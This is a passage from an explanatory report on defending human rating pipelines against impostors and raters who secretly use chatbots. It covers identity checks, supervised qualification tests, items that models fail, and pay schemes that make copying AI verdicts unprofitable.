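An identity check can stop someone from using another person's licence to enter the expert tier. Impostors are well documented. Biometric Update's *From hiring to management deepfake scams target remote workplace* cites a US Justice Department statement that more than 300 American firms had unknowingly hired impostors with ties to North Korea for IT work. Waugh (2025), in *Virtual reality*, investigated experts widely quoted in the British press; one turned out not to exist, and another declined to provide credentials.

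There is less evidence about how many impostors the checks stop. Video calls can be faked. In a survey for Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025), 37% of 302 cybersecurity leaders reported deepfakes in video calls. Their organisations had each seen at least one incident, so the share of calls with a deepfake may still be tiny. A bigger limitation is that a check at hiring can't establish who is rating a month later. Occasional repeat checks help, but a genuine doctor can pass them all and still copy a chatbot's verdicts.

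Identity checks take up honest raters' time, reduce their privacy, and may exclude people who lack the right documents. Letting raters choose the method can reduce this burden. *The age of impersonators and AI* (Looi, 2026) describes an editorial team's plan to verify journalists through a second channel of their choice besides email.

Checks on internet addresses can wrongly flag people who live together. In Xu and Malkin's study, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk workers and none of the Prolific participants had closely related addresses, which may indicate coordination. But Kauffman, who worked on Mechanical Turk and later helped organise its workers, says the platform's security systems could ban people for sharing an address with family members. Raters who share an address should therefore be checked further before anyone removes them.

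### Supervised tests

Supervising a qualification test is the most direct way to guard against a model taking it, though the evidence for this from rating work is indirect. Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 students and saw none of them browsing other websites, which was common among their online participants. But they had told the students whether to use a language model, so the pilot doesn't show how much cheating supervision prevents.

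A supervised test can also check whether a rater belongs in their current tier. If a rater scores 90% unsupervised and 70% on similar items under supervision, outside help is one explanation. With 20 items in each test, a drop of that size could easily be luck, but with 50 in each it probably isn't. Nerves or an unfamiliar computer could also lower the score, so the rater should be able to retake the supervised test.

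Kauffman says that carers and people with disabilities turned to Mechanical Turk because they needed flexible work. A certification test at a fixed time and place could exclude them, even if they are good raters. Paying raters for the session, offering several time slots and allowing remote supervision would help, although cheating is easier under remote supervision.

### Fresh items and items that models fail

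New calibration items make shared answers useless, and they put honest raters at little disadvantage as long as they are no harder than the old ones. An evaluator can also look for leaks by comparing scores on new and old items of similar difficulty. But new items don't stop a rater from asking a chatbot, which can judge an item it has never seen.

To keep AI agents from passing certification, an evaluator needs items that people can judge correctly and current models can't. *Generative Gap Filling (2026)* cites a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, but only 17% of AI agents did. If 100 of 1,000 accounts were agents and both groups passed at these rates, the check would let through 17 agents and 882 people. That would cut the agents' share from 10% to about 2%, but it would also turn away 18 honest people.

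This catches fully automated accounts, but a person can watch the video and then ask a chatbot to do the rating, so the difficult items should look like the real work. Such items exist. In the experiment with Google's AI fact-checker, unassisted people were right more often than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident. Evaluators need to keep testing these items on new models, because newer chatbots may be able to answer them correctly. Many of the items may also be hard for honest raters.

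Questions without a right answer can also help identify people who may be using AI. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Such an answer could help an evaluator decide whose work to check, but it isn't enough to justify dismissing someone.

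### Pay that rewards accuracy

Paying more for right answers gives honest raters a reason to take care, but it also gives others a reason to consult AI. Gilardi and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at classifying tweets and news articles, and cost about a thirtieth as much. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries attributed to AI kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for those attributed to people. A bonus for keeping those keywords would have favoured the workers who used AI.

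An evaluator can reduce this incentive by scoring items that a common chatbot gets right separately from those it gets wrong, then averaging the two scores. Suppose the chatbot is right on 90 of 100 items. A rater who copies it is right on 90% of all items, but scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%. A rater who always reverses its verdict also averages 50%. A rater who works alone and is right 80% of the time on both groups averages 80%. As with the false approval rate, the second group needs enough items to give a reliable score, and a rater may use a different chatbot with different weaknesses.

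*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth (2025)* proposes a related method that needs no answer key. It rewards workers when their answers help predict other workers' answers better than language models' answers alone can, so simply copying a model earns little. The researchers tested the method's assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five kinds of model. They warn that it suits simple cheating, and that detecting more elaborate cheating may require checking many answers against the truth.

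Both approaches can cost honest raters money. A specialist who makes some of the same mistakes as the chatbot would score badly on the first, and one who independently reaches the same judgments as the model would earn little on the second. An evaluator should therefore pay raters a fair rate for their time and use these scores only to award bonuses or decide who needs a supervised test.
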